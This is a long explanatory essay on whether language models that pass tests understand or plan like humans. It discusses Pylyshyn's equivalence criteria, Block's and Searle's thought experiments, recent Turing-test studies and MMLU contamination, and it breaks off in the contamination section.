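# Whether passing tests shows that a language model understands or plans like a human

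## Matching answers and matching processes

Large language models are computer programs that continue text, and people use them to answer questions, write software and work out plans. They now pass many tests that teachers and psychologists wrote for people. Computer scientists, psychologists and philosophers disagree about what passing shows. Some take it as a sign that the program understands the subject, while others say it shows only that the program produces the same answers as a person who understands it.

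Suppose a student and a language model both score 86 out of 100 on the same logistics exam. Both then get a planning problem with three parcels, a van with room for two, and a bridge that closes at noon. They write the same plan, and it is valid, meaning that each action is possible when it is taken and every parcel ends up at the right address.

This result might be used to argue that the model understands logistics and planned the deliveries, or that it did so the way the student did. These two claims are easy to confuse. A chess program that examines millions of positions before each move does something most engineers would call planning, though no grandmaster works that way, so an inhuman process does not settle whether a system plans. A resemblance in some detail, such as slowing down over the same hard questions, would not show that the model understood them either.

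### Some facts about language models

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its core is a neural network, usually a transformer, which performs a long series of arithmetic operations using a very large number of adjustable values called weights. During training, an automatic procedure runs the network over huge amounts of text and adjusts the weights so that it predicts the next token better. Developers then train it further, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer or that a checker finds correct. After release, the weights typically stay fixed until the next version, as Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) note in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, a theoretical paper on comparing human and machine cognition. They add that the training text is mostly finished work, such as published papers and edited articles, because people rarely record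 the attempts they abandoned.

When someone types a question, the network uses it to compute internal numbers called activations, and from these it computes a probability for each possible next token. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Because the activations change with each question while the weights stay fixed, a researcher who wants to know how a model reached a particular answer looks at the activations.

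Many current models write a long reasoning trace before they answer. Richardson and colleagues, reviewing experiments on these traces, call them at best a partial and unreliable record of the process that produces the answer, since a trace can leave out things that influenced it. They add that writing the trace contributes to the computation when a problem is too hard for the model to solve without intermediate steps. Because its tokens go back into the network, a trace can be part of the process even when it describes that process poorly.

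The system people use often includes more than the network. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes an acting system as a model plus a "harness", the code that composes the model's inputs, calls outside tools and feeds the results back. If the harness in the logistics exam had handed the parcel problem to a route-planning program, that program would have produced the plan, and "the model planned the deliveries" would be a bad description of what happened.

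A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. A model is "human-level" on a benchmark if its score equals or exceeds that of some group of people on the same items. The group may be paid volunteers, students or specialists, and the score the model has to reach depends on which group is used. A model and a person can also get the same total by losing marks on different questions. On a geography exam, for example, each might lose 14 marks, the student on the essay question and the model on the map-reading question.

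### Weak and strong equivalence

Psychologists had terms for this problem long before language models. In *Computation and Cognition* (1984), the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that thinking is literally a kind of computation, and that this is a hypothesis to test. If he is right, a computer program can serve as a theory of how people perform a task, and we need to specify what would make that theory true.

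Giving the right answers is not enough to show that a language model understands or plans like a human. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, however they arrive at them. *Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition* (Dawson, 2022) explains that Pylyshyn's strong equivalence also requires the two systems to use the same algorithm, or step-by-step procedure, built from the same basic operations. Pylyshyn calls a system's set of basic operations its functional architecture. The system can perform these operations directly, much as a programming language has certain instructions built in.

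The notion of "same procedure" depends on the condition about basic operations, because a procedure is a series of steps, and what counts as one step depends on what the system can do in a single operation. If a machine has to run a small program to imitate one step of a person's procedure, then on Pylyshyn's account it is not running that procedure directly.

Dawson illustrates weak equivalence with ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s. ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist by fitting the user's sentences into templates and turning them into replies. Weizenbaum had not tried to model language understanding, yet he reported that it was very hard to convince some users that they were not talking to a person. In Alan Turing's test, a judge converses with hidden people and machines and tries to tell them apart. The test compares only outputs, so passing it can show weak equivalence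 at most. Strictly, neither Turing's test nor the logistics exam can show even that, because weak equivalence covers every input and a test samples only a few.

In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr drew a related distinction between three levels at which an information-processing system can be described. The computational level covers what function the system computes and why that function suits the task. The algorithmic level covers the representations and procedure the system uses. The implementation level covers the physical material that carries out the procedure. Richardson and colleagues match weak equivalence with agreement at Marr's computational level and Pylyshyn's strong equivalence with agreement at the algorithmic level. LibreTexts' *Implementing Architectures* explains that the functional architecture also belongs to the algorithmic level, although its name suggests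 hardware. A brain and a silicon chip could therefore be strongly equivalent in principle, though they would need the same basic operations.

### Three ways to reach 1081

School arithmetic is the standard example of an algorithm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* uses it to show that following an algorithm takes no ingenuity. Three systems might all answer 1081 when given 23 × 47.

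Three programs can multiply 23 by 47 and get the same answer by different processes. The first looks up the product in a stored table. The second starts from zero and adds 23 forty-seven times. The third uses column multiplication. It calculates 7 × 23 = 161 and 4 × 23 = 92, shifts the 92 one place to the left to make 920, and adds 161 and 920 to get 1081.

If the table covers every pair of two-digit numbers, it has 8,100 entries. The three systems give the same answers to all of these problems, so no exam made up of them, however long, can distinguish the systems, though other observations can.

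| | Stored table | Repeated addition | Column multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work for 23 × 47 | 1 look-up | 47 additions | 4 single-digit products |
| Work for 23 × 94 | 1 look-up | 94 additions | 4 single-digit products |
| Work for 47 × 23 | 1 look-up | 23 additions | 4 single-digit products |
| Work for 2,323 × 4,747 | no entry | 4,747 additions | 16 single-digit products |
| Likely slips on 23 × 47 | 1058 or 1128 (a neighbouring entry) | 1058 or 1104 (a miscount by one) | 253 (no shift) or 1061 (a lost carry) |

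(Column multiplication also needs a few additions to join the products up.)

Changes in timing reveal which system is the adder. Doubling the second number doubles its work, and swapping the two numbers roughly halves it, while the other two systems hardly change. Total time is much less informative, since a fast machine that adds 47 times will beat a slow child who multiplies in columns. Pylyshyn's chapter *Constraining Functional Architecture* (1984) turns this into a criterion called complexity equivalence, which requires the number of steps to vary with the input in the same way in both systems. An unbranching run of steps in one system may correspond to a single larger step in the other. A loop may not if the number of repetitions depends on the input, so repeated addition does not count as one basic operation called "multiply". Pylyshyn holds that complexity equivalence is necessary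 for strong equivalence but not sufficient.

Errors also help identify the process, though one error may not be enough. The answer 1058, which is 23 × 46, could come from either a miscount or reading the wrong entry in the table. A series of wrong answers that are all multiples of 23 would point to the adder. An answer of 253 is hard to explain unless someone forgot to shift a row in long multiplication.

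The simplest way to expose the table is to test larger numbers, for which it has no answers. Someone could extend it, but a table for ten-digit numbers would need 81 billion billion entries. The adder would eventually produce an answer, but it would take far too long. The table's missing answers are a different sort of evidence from timing. They show that the table was never even weakly equivalent to the other two over all whole numbers, which the choice of test problems had hidden.

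Psychologists have used each of these methods on people. Buller's *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* describes a 1966 experiment in which Saul Sternberg showed people a list of one to six digits and then asked whether a certain digit had been on it. Response times rose with the length of the list but did not depend on where in the list the digit stood. This suggested that people scan the whole list in memory, rather than stopping when they find the digit, as one might expect. Both procedures give the same yes or no answers, so Sternberg used response times to distinguish them.

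Pylyshyn's chapter gives BUGGY, a model of children's mistakes in subtraction, as an example of evidence from errors. John Seely Brown and Richard Burton built it without any timing data. Mistakes that had looked random and silly turned out to follow from a large number of small, detailed rules. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon studied the intermediate states. They had a man think aloud while he worked out which digits make DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT a correct sum, and turned his words into a map of 238 successive states of knowledge. Dawson reports that a program with 14 rules reproduced about 80 per cent of that map. Like a model's reasoning trace, a person's thinking aloud can be an unreliable record of the process. Pylyshyn warns that people skip steps and sometimes rationalize after the fact.

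All this evidence is indirect. Response time indicates the number of steps only if a given kind of step takes about the same time whenever it occurs. Pylyshyn concedes that this is a further assumption, which other methods have to support. In a computer, for example, a delay may occur because a disk arm had farther to travel. He also argues that a program that printed a predicted response time next to each answer would not be a model of the process, however accurate its predictions, because the time has to result from the work done. Buller argues that timing can favour one theory of a mental procedure over another only if each kind of computational step corresponds to a kind of brain event, so that nobody can study the procedure without also studying the brain. A transformer does roughly the same amount of calculation for each token, hard or easy, so timing it provides little information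 unless it is free to write more tokens for harder problems.

### Two meanings of "functional"

A common argument for crediting models with understanding uses the word "function" in two senses. It starts from functionalism, a leading view in the philosophy of mind, which holds that a mental state is defined by its function and not by what it is made of. It then adds that the model functions as an understanding person does, and concludes that the model understands. In functionalism, a state's function is its causal role, including how it interacts with other mental states, but the claim about the model uses the word to mean only that it gives the same answers.

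Buller separates the two meanings with an example from Owen Flanagan. A computer receives 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 and gives back 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 126. It might be computing

(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) + n

because the product is zero for the inputs 1 to 5, and for 6 it is 120, to which the rule adds 6. The rule also predicts 727 for the input 7. But the programmer might have written a fussier ending, + (2n − n), which doubles n and then takes n away again. Flanagan calls the two rules functionally equivalent and would accept either as an explanation of what the computer does.

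The two rules are weakly equivalent, because they give the same output for every input. Buller objects that they are rival hypotheses about what goes on inside the computer, and at most one of them is true. Under only one of the rules does the computer pass through a state in which it holds 2n. For Buller, two procedures P and Q are strongly equivalent if they are weakly equivalent and a mapping f links their intermediate states. Each state S that a system passes through when it runs P must have exactly one counterpart f(S) in Q, and wherever P leads from S to S′, Q must lead from f(S) to f(S′). The fussy rule is not strongly equivalent to the other rule, because its extra states have no counterparts.

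According to functionalism, a state is a belief because of what causes it, which other states it leads to, and what the person does as a result. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the computational theory of mind gives the example of two people, one who hopes that there is a cat on the mat and one who believes it. Both may have the same representation, but they stand in different functional relations to it. Such relations hold between inner states, whereas an exam shows only questions and answers. A machine that looked up every answer in an enormous stored table could give the same answers as a person with almost no processing in between. Behaviourists, who hold that behaviour alone settles the matter, can accept the argument from the exam, but functionalists developed their view partly to replace behaviourism.

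Any general-purpose computer can, given enough time and memory, compute whatever any other can. Some functionalists infer that the material and organisation of the machine cannot matter to the mind. In *The Myth of the Turing Machine*, Eliasmith replies that this kind of equivalence does not support the conclusions functionalists draw from it, and that function and implementation are harder to separate than they assume. His first point seems right even if the second is doubtful, because the adder and the column multiplier are equivalent in this sense, and a claim about internal roles has to distinguish them.

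### How fine a description

Suppose, then, that the comparison has to look inside. How closely should it look?

Whether two systems share a process depends on how finely the process is described. For example, two adults might both multiply 23 by 47 in columns, but one recalls that 7 × 3 is 21 while the other counts on from 14, and one writes down the carried digit while the other remembers it. A description that includes these details makes their processes different. If it went down to single neurons, no two people would share a process, and even one person's process would differ from Monday to Tuesday. A coarser description, such as "takes in two numbers, operates on them, gives out the product", fits both adults, but it also fits a system that looks up the product in a stored table. With a coarse enough description, almost any two systems share a process.

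Pylyshyn saw this as one of the hardest problems in modelling the mind. He quotes Newell and Simon on what goes wrong when a theorist chooses steps of the wrong size. If the steps are too large, the real problem-solving happens inside one of them, and the theory doesn't explain it. If they are too small, each looks arbitrary by itself, because the description has broken up the larger plan that gives the reason for it.

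Pylyshyn proposes to stop breaking a process down once it reaches operations that are basic for the system. Signs of intermediate states inside an operation are evidence that it isn't basic, as is an amount of work that varies with the input. So is a change in the operation when the person's beliefs change, which Pylyshyn calls cognitive penetrability. Dawson's example is mental maps. Stephen Kosslyn had found that people who scan a memorized map in their mind's eye take longer to reach places farther away, which looked like a built-in property of mental images. Liam Bannon repeated the experiment and got the same result. But when he changed the instructions and asked only for the compass direction of the second place from the first, the link between distance and time disappeared. So the original times probably reflected what people took the task to be, and scanning of that sort is not a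 basic operation.

Pylyshyn acknowledges that researchers can't apply this method mechanically. He grants that no set of necessary and sufficient conditions identifies the basic operations, that what counts as basic depends on the theory, and that his two main tests might not agree. Comparing people with language models adds another difficulty. Engineers know a transformer's elementary operations exactly because they wrote them, but those operations are additions and multiplications of activations, and knowing them does not reveal what procedure the trained network follows when it multiplies 23 by 47. For the brain, researchers have settled neither the operations nor the procedure.

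The question is still meaningful despite the problem of grain, but a reasonable answer has to take the level of detail into account. Two adults who multiply in columns both understand multiplication. If their methods differ at some level of detail, a difference at that level cannot show that a child or a machine lacks understanding. Understanding therefore does not require strong equivalence to a particular person. Anyone claiming that a model works like a human needs to specify a level of description and know something about how much people vary at that level.

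### Matching on features of activity

Richardson and colleagues propose a grade between the two that Pylyshyn left. They think his standard too demanding for a brain and a transformer, and weak equivalence too lax. Their middle grade compares systems on seven features of the activity of solving a problem, each of which different materials may realize in different ways:

- making many attempts and improving them through failure;
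- returning to the same material on later occasions and building on earlier attempts;
- tolerating uncertainty, which includes noticing that a problem is ill-posed and holding back a premature answer;
- letting the material (a proof, a canvas, a set of data) change the course of the work;
- judging which problems and which moves are worth pursuing;
- being answerable to other people and their objections;
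- being shaped by the work, so that the solver approaches the next problem differently.

Richardson and colleagues call this middle grade "strong equivalence" and rename Pylyshyn's relation "hard equivalence". This can be confusing, because in the older and more widespread usage, strong equivalence means the same procedure built on the same basic operations. Their version is better called a match on seven features, which can be partial and is complete when all seven agree. They judge that none of the nine kinds of AI system they examined implements all seven features, and that Centaur, a language model trained to predict people's choices in psychology experiments, reaches only weak equivalence.

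There is a case that the choice of features is principled. The features do not depend on any one task, and an observer can score them in both a person's thinking aloud and a machine's log. They are all parts of one cycle, in which a solver tries something, runs into difficulty, reconsiders the problem and tries again. They also describe problem solving at a level where people who work in different ways still resemble each other, which is needed to solve the problem of grain.

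But the list comes from accounts of scientists, artists and skilled professionals at work over months or years, and it fits such work better than it fits an exam. A student who correctly multiplies 23 × 47 column by column shows almost none of the seven features, and neither does the stored table or the adder. The criterion therefore doesn't distinguish the three on that problem, although distinguishing them was the reason for looking past the answers. Richardson and colleagues could reply that they mean problems a solver has to work out by trial and revision. That is fair, but it leaves out much of what people ordinarily call understanding, such as following a sentence. Someone with severe amnesia, who remembers little from one day to the next, can follow a conversation while falling short on at least two of the features.

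The paper defines intelligence as the activity itself, not as a stored competence that shows in results. Accepting this definition gives a reason to look for features of activity, but someone who thinks of understanding as a capacity, which a person still has when asleep, does not yet have that reason. Richardson and colleagues propose tests for these features and predict that a system designed to implement one will score higher on the matching test than the system it replaces, even when their outputs are equally good. The paper is theoretical and so far reports no data. The predicted result would show that the test measures the feature, but not that the feature belongs on the paper's list.

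The result also depends heavily on one of the paper's scoring rules. For AI systems, building on earlier attempts counts only when the solver itself carries the results forward, and notes that it reads back do not count. All nine kinds of system fall short on this feature. Yet the paper's example of the same feature in animals is trails that build up over time. It also presents a slime mould as a real case of the cycle, with a memory stored in its surroundings, because the mould avoids ground it has covered by sensing the slime it left there. By that standard, an AI system that kept notes and consulted them would pass too. Perhaps a trail is part of the organism in some way that a notes file is not part of a program, but the paper would have to argue for that.

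## Whether perfect performance is possible without understanding

Two people can multiply by different methods and both understand multiplication, so a difference in process does not by itself show that a system lacks understanding. But some philosophers have argued that a system could answer everything as well as a person does and still understand nothing. Much of the debate goes back to a game that Alan Turing described in 1950.

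### Turing's game

Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was "too meaningless to deserve discussion", and proposed replacing it with one about a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. Turing asked whether a computer could play the man's part well. He predicted that by about the end of the century an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine after five minutes.

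On one view, a computer that plays well thinks, because thinking simply is the ability to play well. On another, playing well is evidence of thinking, in the way that the right paper and watermark are evidence that a banknote is real. The difference matters when someone produces a counterexample, a machine that plays well without thinking. Such a machine would refute the first view but not necessarily the second. Similarly, a perfect forgery would prove that looking real doesn't make a banknote real, since a real note has to come from the central bank. Shopkeepers could still go by the look of a note as long as such forgeries were rare.

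It is unclear which view Turing held. The philosopher Ned Block reads him as defining intelligence by behaviour. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, argues that Turing was replacing the question of whether machines can think, and declined to discuss whether a machine that passes is really intelligent. Turing's remark that the original question is meaningless supports Rapaport's reading. But many later writers have treated passing as a definition of intelligence, and the best-known objections are aimed at them as much as at Turing.

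### How models do in the game

Judges in Turing tests now often mistake a program for a person. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), each judge talked for five minutes with either a person or a program. Judges took GPT-4 for a human 54 per cent of the time, ELIZA 22 per cent and real people 67 per cent.

In 2025 the same two researchers ran a version of the test closer to Turing's. Each judge exchanged messages with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then chose which was the person. When the researchers instructed GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, judges chose it over the real person 73 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. *AI can seem more human than real humans*, an account of the study from UC San Diego, where it took place, describes this as the first time that models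 in Turing's set-up have seemed human as often as people do.

Without the persona, judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 36 per cent of the time. Its weights were the same in both conditions, so whatever it understood about the world was presumably the same too, and the instruction mainly changed how it came across. This fits Jones and Bergen's earlier study, in which the judges' reasons had more to do with style and social or emotional cues than with traditional notions of intelligence.

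Later, smaller tests have had mixed results. *Cultural Competence in Context: A Large Language Model Passes the Turing Test in Finland* (2026) describes a three-party test in Finnish that 36 people completed in May 2026. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) put 17 people and 19 models into group discussions in which everyone was both judge and respondent, and people still sometimes mistook models for humans. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) reports that interrogators identified ChatGPT-4 in nine of ten tests. Ten games with an older model are weak evidence about current ones, but the paper sensibly recommends longer conversations, which give judges time to ask more searching questions.

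Rapaport also thinks that the outcome depends on the judge. A "credulous" judge has a friendly chat, while an "incredulous" one is an expert who probes for weaknesses. He believes that current models satisfy credulous judges but not incredulous ones. He lists 18 things that an expert might look for, including starting a conversation unprompted and revising beliefs, and grants that models may already do some of them. Passing a stricter judge's test would be more impressive, but an argument by Block shows that intelligence still wouldn't consist in passing.

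### A machine that looks everything up

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block first improves the definition of intelligence he wants to attack. By intelligence he means having thought or reason at all. If fooling a judge were enough for intelligence, whether a machine was intelligent would depend on how gullible people are. So he removes the judge and supposes that someone has specified what counts as a sensible reply. Under the improved definition, intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks.

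Block describes a machine with this capacity. Its programmers list every conversation that people could type in an hour in which one party's replies are all sensible. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types that conversation's second sentence. When the person answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and types the fourth sentence of one of them. It continues like this until the hour is up. The argument runs as follows:

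1. If intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks, then every system with that capacity is intelligent.
2. A machine that only looks up its replies in a list of stored conversations could have that capacity.
3. Such a machine is not intelligent.
4. So intelligence is not the capacity to reply sensibly.

Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it. The process need not be human. He imagines Martians who trade with people and write for their journals, but whose minds turn out to work differently from ours, and he thinks it would be crude chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. He claims only that at least one kind of process is not good enough for intelligence.

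Block supports the third premise by pointing out that if the machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other. The games are brilliant, but they are no evidence that the man can play. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply by Hanoch Ben-Yami, accepts that the machine lacks intelligence but argues that its linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner process, shows this. For example, the machine can't discuss anything that happened after its programmers finished. Block had already answered that a castaway who has heard no news for 25 years may still be intelligent.

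A more obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine. Take a conversation of only 100 words, less than a minute of speech, and suppose that any of 10,000 words can appear in each position. The number of possible strings is

10,000¹⁰⁰ = (10⁴)¹⁰⁰ = 10⁴⁰⁰

The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to store 10³²⁰ strings to hold all 10⁴⁰⁰. Most of the strings are nonsense, but even if only one in 10²⁰⁰ made sense, 10²⁰⁰ would remain, still far more than the number of atoms. Block's own estimate for an hour of conversation is 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, based on 100 sentences with 10¹⁵ meaningful possibilities for each.

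Block suggests ways to reduce the number of branches. The programmers could store just one reply to each remark, so that the tree branches only at the other person's remarks. They could also limit the conversation to Basic English, a simplified English with 850 words. If the other person types half of the conversation's 100 words, these two changes reduce the number of branches to 850⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁴⁶. That is still far too many to store, even though the conversation would last less than a minute.

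Block's main answer is that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is arguing against a claim about what intelligence is. Suppose someone defines a widow as a woman who wears black. The definition would be wrong even if every woman in black happened to be a widow, because a married woman could wear black without becoming a widow. In the same way, a definition of intelligence has to correctly classify even machines too large to fit in the universe.

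This answer works against a definition of intelligence, but it is less effective against the weaker claim that any system that could really exist, and that replied sensibly for an hour, would be intelligent. Block says that no one has given a reason to expect such a principle to be useful in psychology. He also argues that if any laws of nature rule out his machine, they are presumably laws of physics, not psychology, so the principle could not be a law of human psychology. Daniel Dennett suggested to him that the definition also require the system to reply sensibly without a search that grows exponentially. Block answers, rightly, that this concedes his point, since the new condition concerns the process. Still, any machine small enough to build has to produce most of its replies in a long, open conversation without having stored them in advance.

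A language model with a trillion weights has nowhere near enough room to store the 10¹⁴⁶ branches of Block's look-up table. Although it sometimes repeats passages from its training text, it also composes replies to remarks that no one has made before. Block denied that his machine was intelligent because its replies merely echoed its programmers, and that reason does not apply to a language model. He says that if engineers built a machine with general mechanisms for learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own. His argument still refutes the behavioral definition of intelligence, but it does not support the idea that a language model is just a very large look-up table.

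### The Chinese room

John Searle's argument is more ambitious because it applies to every program. In *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), he attacks what he calls strong AI, the view that a computer with the right program literally understands. His example is a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one kind of story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. The program could answer that the man did not eat the hamburger, although the story does not say so.

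Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which Chinese symbols to hand out in response to the ones he receives, and he identifies the symbols only by their shapes. The people outside call some of the symbols a story and others questions. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he has no idea what any of them mean. Laid out as premises, the argument is:

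1. A person who knows no Chinese could carry out by hand any program that answers questions in Chinese.
2. The person would not understand Chinese as a result.
3. A computer running the program has nothing relevant to understanding that the person lacks.
4. So running a program is not enough for understanding, whatever the program is.

If this is right, even strong equivalence in Pylyshyn's sense would not give a computer understanding, because the man in the room could follow the same procedure as a Chinese speaker's mind. Block does not go this far, since he holds that some systems that manipulate symbols are intelligent. In his view, their intelligence depends on whether the causal relations among their inner states mirror those among ours.

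According to the "systems reply" to the third premise, the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the stored symbols and his scratch paper, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorize everything and work outdoors. The system would then be part of him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. This answer assumes that if something inside a person understood Chinese, the person would too. That isn't obvious, since a person's visual system works out how far away things are by processes the person knows nothing about. Searle also objects that the reply includes no argument that the system understands. This is a fair complaint, but he also needs an argument for his claim that the system has only meaningless symbols.

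Some of the example's force comes from picturing a man with a rulebook. A trillion-weight model that uses all its weights for every token performs about two trillion multiplications and additions per token. At one operation per second, the man would need more than 60,000 years to produce a single token. This is a reason to be careful with confident intuitions about what would be going on in his head, though it does not show that the process would involve understanding.

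The "robot reply" puts the computer inside a robot with a camera and limbs, so that its symbols have causal connections to the things they stand for. Searle says this reply already concedes that manipulating symbols is not enough. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the legs, but he doesn't know this and only follows the rules.

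The journalist Robert Wright argues in Nonzero's *Yes, AIs 'understand' things* that language models have overturned Searle's argument. Searle wrote that programs have "only a syntax but no semantics", and Wright replies that a model does connect words to meanings. During training it gives each word a position in a space with thousands of dimensions, where words with similar meanings lie close together. Wright's simplified version has two dimensions, deadliness and speed. In it, a rattlesnake at (8, 3) is about 3.2 units from a scorpion at (5, 2) and 7.3 from a tiger at (10, 10). Wright adds that many models now also process images, so they can identify an apple in front of a phone's camera.

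The part about cameras is weaker than it looks, because it is a version of the robot reply and Wright does not address Searle's rejoinder to it. The fact that a model is a neural network rather than a list of handwritten rules does not help much either. Searle considered a program that simulates every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain, and he had the man run it by opening and closing valves in a system of water pipes. He could equally have the man do arithmetic with Wright's coordinates. The example of language models does weaken the comparison behind the third premise. The rules in Searle's room need not relate the symbol for a tiger to the symbol for a snake, whereas a trained model has an elaborate structure of such relations and uses it to produce its answers.

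Kim, in *Understanding Is Not a Scalar*, makes this more limited claim. He argues that the Chinese room persuades people because it presents a particular kind of machine, with fixed rules that someone wrote in advance, and that current models are not like this. He does not claim that they understand. What he proposes to look for is a match between a model's internal similarities and similarities in the world. If f(a) and f(b) are the model's representations of two things a and b, the condition is

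similarity in the model of f(a) and f(b) ≈ similarity in the world of a and b

Wright's map meets the condition if rattlesnakes are more like scorpions than like tigers in the respects the map covers. Kim's main evidence is that models with different training, including some trained on text and some on images, develop similar internal structures. He acknowledges that this compares models with each other and not with the world, and later work found that part of the similarity was an effect of the models' size. He also cites the more direct finding that models trained only on text represented the geographic coordinates of places. But Kim warns that tracking a structure is not the same as grasping it, just as a thermostat tracks temperature without understanding heat.

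### The octopus

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller proposed a different thought experiment in 2020. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict how each person will reply. It then cuts the cable and starts to answer in place of one of them. It handles small talk well, and when the other person describes a home-made coconut catapult, a compliment is a convincing enough reply. Then a bear attacks, and the person asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus cannot help because it has no idea what bears or sticks are.

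Bender and Koller's argument has three premises:

1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and something outside language, in particular what a speaker intends to communicate.
2. A language model learns from expressions alone.
3. Nothing can learn the relation from expressions alone.

Bender and Koller conclude that a model trained only on text does not learn meaning, and so does not understand. But unlike Searle in his room, the octopus is eventually found out, so its story is not an example of perfect performance without understanding. It is closer to a prediction that a system without understanding will fail when it faces something new.

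The prediction seems wrong, because current models give sensible answers to questions like the one about the bear. Bender and Koller could reasonably reply that the octopus had only two people's messages to learn from, while a model's training text includes survival guides and many stories about bears. But then the example no longer tests whether a model understands, and the argument has to rest on its premises.

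The second premise is no longer true of many models, since developers also train them on images and on people's ratings of their answers. Bender and Koller defined a language model as one trained only to predict strings, so their conclusion does not cover these models. The third premise is harder to assess. If a model can recover the relative positions of cities from text alone, then text contains more information about the world than one might expect. A defender of the premise can answer that such a map still doesn't connect the word "Paris" to the city itself. Bender and Koller also hold that language requires an intention to communicate. If they are right, a fluent reply may not show that the model has such an intention, because people tend to assume one in whatever they are talking to, as Rapaport notes.

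### What a possible case can refute

Neither Block nor Searle says how often a system that performs well will lack understanding. Their arguments don't require it, since a single possible case is enough to refute the claim that performing well is all there is to understanding. Both accept that behaviour is normally a reasonable guide. Block says that we usually judge intelligence by what a system does, and that this can mislead us. Searle considers a robot whose behaviour is indistinguishable from a person's over a wide range, and agrees that it would be rational, "indeed irresistible", to attribute mental states to it if we knew nothing more about it. He would change his mind on learning that a program produced the behaviour, but because of his argument about programs, not because he thinks behaviour is poor evidence.

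The thought experiments show at most that performance does not guarantee understanding, not that it is poor evidence of understanding. Block's machine, for example, cannot be built, so it cannot explain why an actual system passed a test. ELIZA is more of a problem in practice, because it exists and understands nothing, yet judges took it for a person in more than a fifth of the games in 2024. This is a good reason not to infer much from five minutes of conversation, but it leaves open how much a harder test could show.

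## What a passed test is evidence of

A test score describes a set of answers. Inferring understanding from it is justified only if a system without understanding would probably have failed the test.

How strongly a pass suggests understanding depends on how often systems without understanding also pass. Suppose 100 of 200 systems understand a subject, and 95 of those 100 pass a test on it. If 5 of the other systems also pass, 95 of the 100 passes come from systems that understand, so a pass raises the chance that a randomly picked system understands the subject from 50 to 95 per cent. If 60 of the others pass, 95 of the 155 passes come from systems that understand, so a pass raises the chance only to 61 per cent.

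Bayes' theorem gives the general rule. If U means that the system understands, then

P(U | pass) = P(pass | U) × P(U) / [P(pass | U) × P(U) + P(pass | not U) × P(not U)]

The two cases differ only in P(pass | not U), the chance that a system without understanding passes, which is 0.05 in the first and 0.60 in the second. Nobody knows this number for language models. To measure it, researchers would need models that they already knew lacked understanding. But they can ask how a model could pass without understanding, and whether a given test prevents that. The questions may be in the training text, their wording may reveal the answers, or the software around the model may solve part of the problem.

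### Questions the model may have seen

MMLU, a popular benchmark, has thousands of multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects. The questions are public, so a model may have trained on them, which researchers call contamination. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) ran three experiments to look for contamination in six models from 2024 and 2025.

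In the first, they took nine questions from each subject, 513 in all, and searched the web for them. They counted a question as contaminated if more than 30 per cent of its eight-word sequences turned up in the top five results, along with the correct answer. This was true of 13.8 per cent of the questions, and of six of the nine in philosophy. They estimate that exposure adds about 4 points to a model's score, but they did not measure this. They multiplied the reported accuracy by the share of contaminated questions and by a fixed factor of 0.4:

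0.74 × 0.138 × 0.4 ≈ 0.04

Exposure to these questions could add at most 13.8 points to a model's score, if the model got all of them right and would otherwise have got them all wrong. Without those points, a score of 74 would fall to about 60, still far above the 25 expected from guessing among four options. But the true share of contaminated questions may be higher, because the search would miss paraphrases and pages outside the search engine's index.

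A copy of a question on the web doesn't prove that a model memorized it, so the second experiment tested whether the models depended on familiar wording. GPT-4o rewrote 100 other questions from six subjects in two ways. One version used different words throughout, and the other described the main people or things indirectly instead of naming them. The six models averaged 61.5 per cent on the original questions, 56.4 on the paraphrases and 54.5 on the indirect versions.

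That is a drop of 7 points from the original to the indirect wording. The paper's breakdown by subject gives a drop of 11.5 points because its average for the original questions is higher. Part of the drop may be unrelated to memory. An indirect description adds a step for any reader, and GPT-4o may have written some of the new versions badly. GPT-4o's accuracy rose by 8.9 points on the paraphrases it had written, while four of the other five models did worse on them.

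The largest drops, 19.8 points each, were in law and ethics. The web search had found the most contamination in science and mathematics, where the drops were smaller: 13.5 points in computer science, 8.3 in biology and 5.1 in mathematics. Reddy M and Karmakar nevertheless take the large drops in law and ethics as confirmation of the web search.

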